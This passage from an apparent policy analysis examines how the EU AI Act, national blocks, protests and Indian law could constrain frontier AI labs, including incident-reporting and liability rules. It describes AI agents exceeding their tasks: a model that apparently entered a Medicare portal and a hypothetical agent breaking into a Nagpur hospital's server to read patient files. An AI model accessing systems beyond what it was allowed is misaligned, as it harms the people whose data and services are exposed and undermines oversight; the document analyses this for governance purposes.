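That percentage does not measure how strong the provisions are, because it counts a duty to label AI-generated pictures the same as a duty to test a frontier model. Some voluntary provisions also have practical force. If a ministry says it will buy only from companies that follow its guidelines, a supplier may treat the guidelines as binding.

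Outside the European Union, none of the twenty jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes close. It requires developers of the very largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks, but a company could arguably comply with little testing. Under Japan's 2025 AI law, companies are asked to cooperate with the government, but there are no penalties. The Australian regulator could require evaluations if parliament gives it the powers Albanese described.

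### What the European AI Act requires

The AI Act places some duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The company must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on its model, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to carry systemic risk, and their makers must also:

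- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with large cyberattacks;
- report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model against theft.

The rules also apply to open-weight models above that threshold, including Chinese ones, if their makers put them on the European market. But it would be hard to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no European business, and the model files would remain on the internet.

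A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter normally requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators, and it sets deadlines for a first incident report, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

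The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short to judge whether it will use them. Under the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission took two years from opening its first case, against X, to issuing its first fine.

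The Act would probably not have covered the model that entered the Medicare portal. Its duties apply only if a company places a model on the market, and it excludes research and testing before that point. The Commission interprets the duties as covering a model's whole life from the start of its main training run, but the company must still eventually put the model on the market. OpenAI says it never intended to release this one. Even if the duties had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to the EU, not to the Australian government.

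### Whether the European rules change models sold elsewhere

The argument that European laws also protect people outside Europe rests on the Brussels effect. If a test required in Europe shows that a model will help plan an attack on a hospital, the lab will probably fix this in the model it sells everywhere, so customers in India benefit too.

The main objection is that labs were already doing much of this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks and tested models for dangerous abilities before the European duties applied. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish such frameworks and report certain incidents, which is partly why Leicht doubts that the European Act adds much. No lab has said publicly that the European Act made it withhold or retrain a frontier model.

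Labs can also respond to European law by delaying products or withholding them from the EU. Google brought its Bard chatbot to the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its launch in the United States and Britain, and made some privacy changes for European regulators. In 2024 Meta kept a model that could process images out of the EU and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment. In both cases, European rules changed what Europeans could use more than they changed the products offered elsewhere.

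The objection shows that the Act adds little while American law has similar requirements. That could change, because Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. If Senate Bill 53 were overturned, the European duties would be the main legal reason for a lab to keep testing when a competitor stopped. So the Act could matter more for preserving today's practices than for creating new ones. It would work only if the Commission were willing to fine an American company and withstand the US government's reaction.

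### Blocks and protests

Individual governments have changed AI products faster than the AI Act has. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. The service returned after about four weeks with clearer privacy information, a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check for Italian users. Shortly before the service returned, OpenAI let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which kept those conversations out of training. The company may have planned that control anyway, but it introduced it while Italy was demanding better privacy protections.

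The clearest case involving India came in January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. India's IT ministry gave X, the social network on which Grok runs, 72 hours to report what it was doing about them, and warned that X could lose its safe harbour, which protects platforms from legal liability for what their users post. X removed thousands of pieces of content and hundreds of accounts. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California began investigations. X then stopped Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, for users worldwide.

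No single government was responsible for that change, and some of the pressure came from within the United States, from California. Still, it shows that India can help change a frontier lab's product within weeks. The harm was visible, local users could complain, and the ministry could enforce a penalty without American help. In the Medicare case, Australia had no product to block because the model was not on sale.

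The effects of protests are harder to see than those of laws. In June 2025, PauseAI campaigners protested outside Google DeepMind's London office because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a safety report. They thought this broke a promise Google had made at the Seoul summit. About 60 British parliamentarians later made the same complaint in an open letter. Google published a safety report with its next major model that November. The protests may have helped, but Google had also signed the European code in the meantime.

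### India's rules

India's AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025, are voluntary. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on computers, data, consumers and crime already cover many of the risks. They also propose a national database where organisations could report AI incidents without fear of punishment.

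The AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, is a network of universities and research groups. It can study risks, develop tests and advise ministries, but it has no legal power to demand a model from a lab, inspect a training run or fine anyone.

India makes binding rules when a harm is familiar. In February 2026 the government changed its rules for online platforms, which must now label AI-generated images and audio and remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. These rules protect people from harmful content, but they would do little to help a hospital if an AI agent broke into its server.

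Incident reporting is the strongest existing duty relevant to AI agents. In April 2022, India's CERT-In issued directions under section 70B of the Information Technology Act that require organisations to report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it or being told of it. Reportable incidents include unauthorised access to computers. The maximum penalty for ignoring the directions is a year in prison, a fine of 10 million rupees (a little over 100,000 dollars), or both.

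### A foreign lab's agent in an Indian hospital

Suppose a lab in San Francisco tests an agent tomorrow, and the agent gets into the computer system of a private hospital in Nagpur while looking for data on diabetes. It reads some patients' files and leaves without anyone at the hospital noticing. The lab finds the intrusion in its logs seven weeks later.

| Who must report | To whom | By when | Law |
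|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | CERT-In | 6 hours after it notices or is told | CERT-In's 2022 directions |
| The lab, arguably | CERT-In | 6 hours after it finds the intrusion | The same directions |
| The hospital, if the intrusion happens after the duty takes effect, due in May 2027 | The Data Protection Board and the patients | Without delay, with full details to the Board within 72 hours | Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 |

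The lab's own duty to report is less certain, and no Indian court has ruled on it. The directions cover any company or service provider. CERT-In's guidance says that they apply to foreign companies with Indian users and that whoever notices an incident should report it. Ministry sources said in September that they count an agent going beyond its task as a cyber incident. If they are right, a lab that took 29 days to report, as OpenAI did in Australia, would be far past the legal deadline. But the lab could argue that the incident happened on someone else's computers and that the directions were written for the organisations attacked.

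These rules do not clearly require the lab to tell the hospital itself. California's Senate Bill 53 would probably not help either. It generally requires a report about loss of control of a model only if someone is injured or killed, and the report goes to a Californian agency.

Liability is even less certain. Section 43 of the Information Technology Act lets the owner of a computer claim compensation from a person who accesses it without permission, and section 75 extends the Act to people abroad if the computer is in India. The hospital could argue that the lab accessed its server through the agent. The lab would answer that it never chose the hospital and did not know what the agent was doing. The hospital's argument is novel but reasonable, because section 43 does not expressly require intent.

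A criminal case would be much harder. Section 66 punishes the same conduct with up to three years in prison, but only if the person acted dishonestly or fraudulently. An agent is not a person in Indian law, and its developers did not try to cheat anyone. If a patient died because the agent disrupted treatment, prosecutors could consider charging someone with causing death by negligence, but they would have to prove that a particular person's carelessness caused the death.

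The hospital could have to compensate its patients even if the lab paid nothing. Under section 43A, companies that are negligent in protecting sensitive data must compensate the people they harm. A hospital that had left a default password in place would be easier to sue than a lab on another continent. The data protection law will replace this rule with penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees for inadequate security.

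Indian courts could hold the lab liable more directly under one existing doctrine. In December 1986, a year after a gas leak in Delhi, the Supreme Court held that a company engaged in a hazardous activity must compensate everyone it harms, however careful it was. A lawyer could argue that training agents able to break into hospital computers is such an activity. The court developed the rule with the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal in mind, and that case also shows how hard it is to hold a foreign company to account. American courts sent the victims' claims back to India, the company settled for 470 million dollars in 1989, and its American chairman never stood trial in India. An AI lab could be even harder to hold to account, since it may have only a sales office in India, where Union Carbide had a factory.

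### What an Indian law could add

The ministry has not published its consultation paper on AI, so there is no government draft law to assess. A member of the governing party introduced a private member's bill on AI ethics and accountability in December 2025, but it focuses on biased and opaque systems, and parliament has not passed a bill of this kind since 1970.

The easiest change would be to name AI developers in the CERT-In directions and require them to notify the affected organisation as well as CERT-In. That would remove the lab's best argument in the Nagpur case. The government might be able to make this change under its existing powers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already told Australia that they would accept a similar duty. But the duty would still depend on labs noticing what their agents do.

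A bill could go further and, as the EU does, require labs above a certain size to appoint a local representative who answers for them. The representative could receive legal notices, and an Indian court could summon them. An offence of failing to prevent harm, on the Australian model, would deal with the problem of intent. Both measures would apply most easily to companies that earn money in India and fear losing it.

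India could also require AI models to be tested before they enter its market, as LaForge and Orr suggest, or it could start with government purchases. If the government bought only models that the AI Safety Institute had tested, it would not need to restrict what private companies use, and India's IT exporters could keep using the best tools. The institute would first need enough specialists to test models quickly.

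### From conduct to pace

No law or protest outside the United States and China is known to have made a frontier lab train its next model more slowly. Italy's intervention led to changes in privacy settings, pressure over Grok led to restrictions on a feature, and Australia helped change how OpenAI reports incidents. A lab can make all these changes and still improve its models as fast as before.

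OpenAI's pauses did affect the pace, but they were short. The first lasted 14 days and the second about 11. If the hacking tasks that the best models can complete double in length every 4.7 months, or about 143 days, then a delay of 25 days costs

2^(25/143) ≈ 1.13

On any given date, the models would handle tasks about 11% shorter than they would have without the pauses. The true effect could be smaller, because other research continued, or larger, because the biggest training run stayed on hold for longer. Other labs also kept working.

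Rules about conduct could still slow development indirectly, because safeguards take time and computing power. OpenAI writes that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely. The wider monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

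Suppose a group of countries required such monitoring from any lab selling in their markets, and every lab had to apply it to all its training. A lab would then do about a sixth less work with the same chips. If its computing power grew fourfold each year, it would make up that loss in about seven weeks, and its models would then improve as fast as before but seven weeks behind schedule. To lower the rate of improvement, the countries would have to keep tightening their requirements as the models became more capable.
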